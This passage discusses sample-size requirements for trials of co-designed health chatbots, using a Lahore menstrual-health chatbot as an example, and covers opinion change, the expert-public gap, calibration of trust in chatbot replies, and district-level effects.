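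Co-design projects are far smaller. The menstrual-health chatbot in Lahore drew on workshops with 30 women. Even a trial with 30 people in each arm could reliably detect a rise from 47% only if it reached about 80%, and that ignores the similarity between people from the same community. Designers can learn from a small workshop that a chatbot's replies are too long, but the sample is too small to show that co-design changes opinion by 10 points.

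Testing whether the gap itself narrows takes even more people, because researchers must measure changes in both expert and public opinion. With equal numbers of each group, detecting a 10-point change in the gap requires about 776 experts and 776 lay people in each arm, before adjusting for clustering by community. The two arms together need about 3,104 people, including 1,552 experts, who are scarce in low-resource settings.

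Calibration would take fewer people to test, because each person can make many judgements. Participants could read 20 replies from the same chatbot, half of them wrong, and decide which to follow. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, each arm would need about 142 people to detect a 5-point improvement, or 277 people across 14 communities after the same adjustment.

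A trial of participants would still not show whether co-design helps everyone else. If 20 people from a district of 20,000 attend workshops and all 20 change their minds, the district's average moves by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Other residents would benefit only through the product. To measure that benefit, researchers could randomly assign new patients to the co-designed chatbot or the developer's original version and compare how many in each group take the right course of action.
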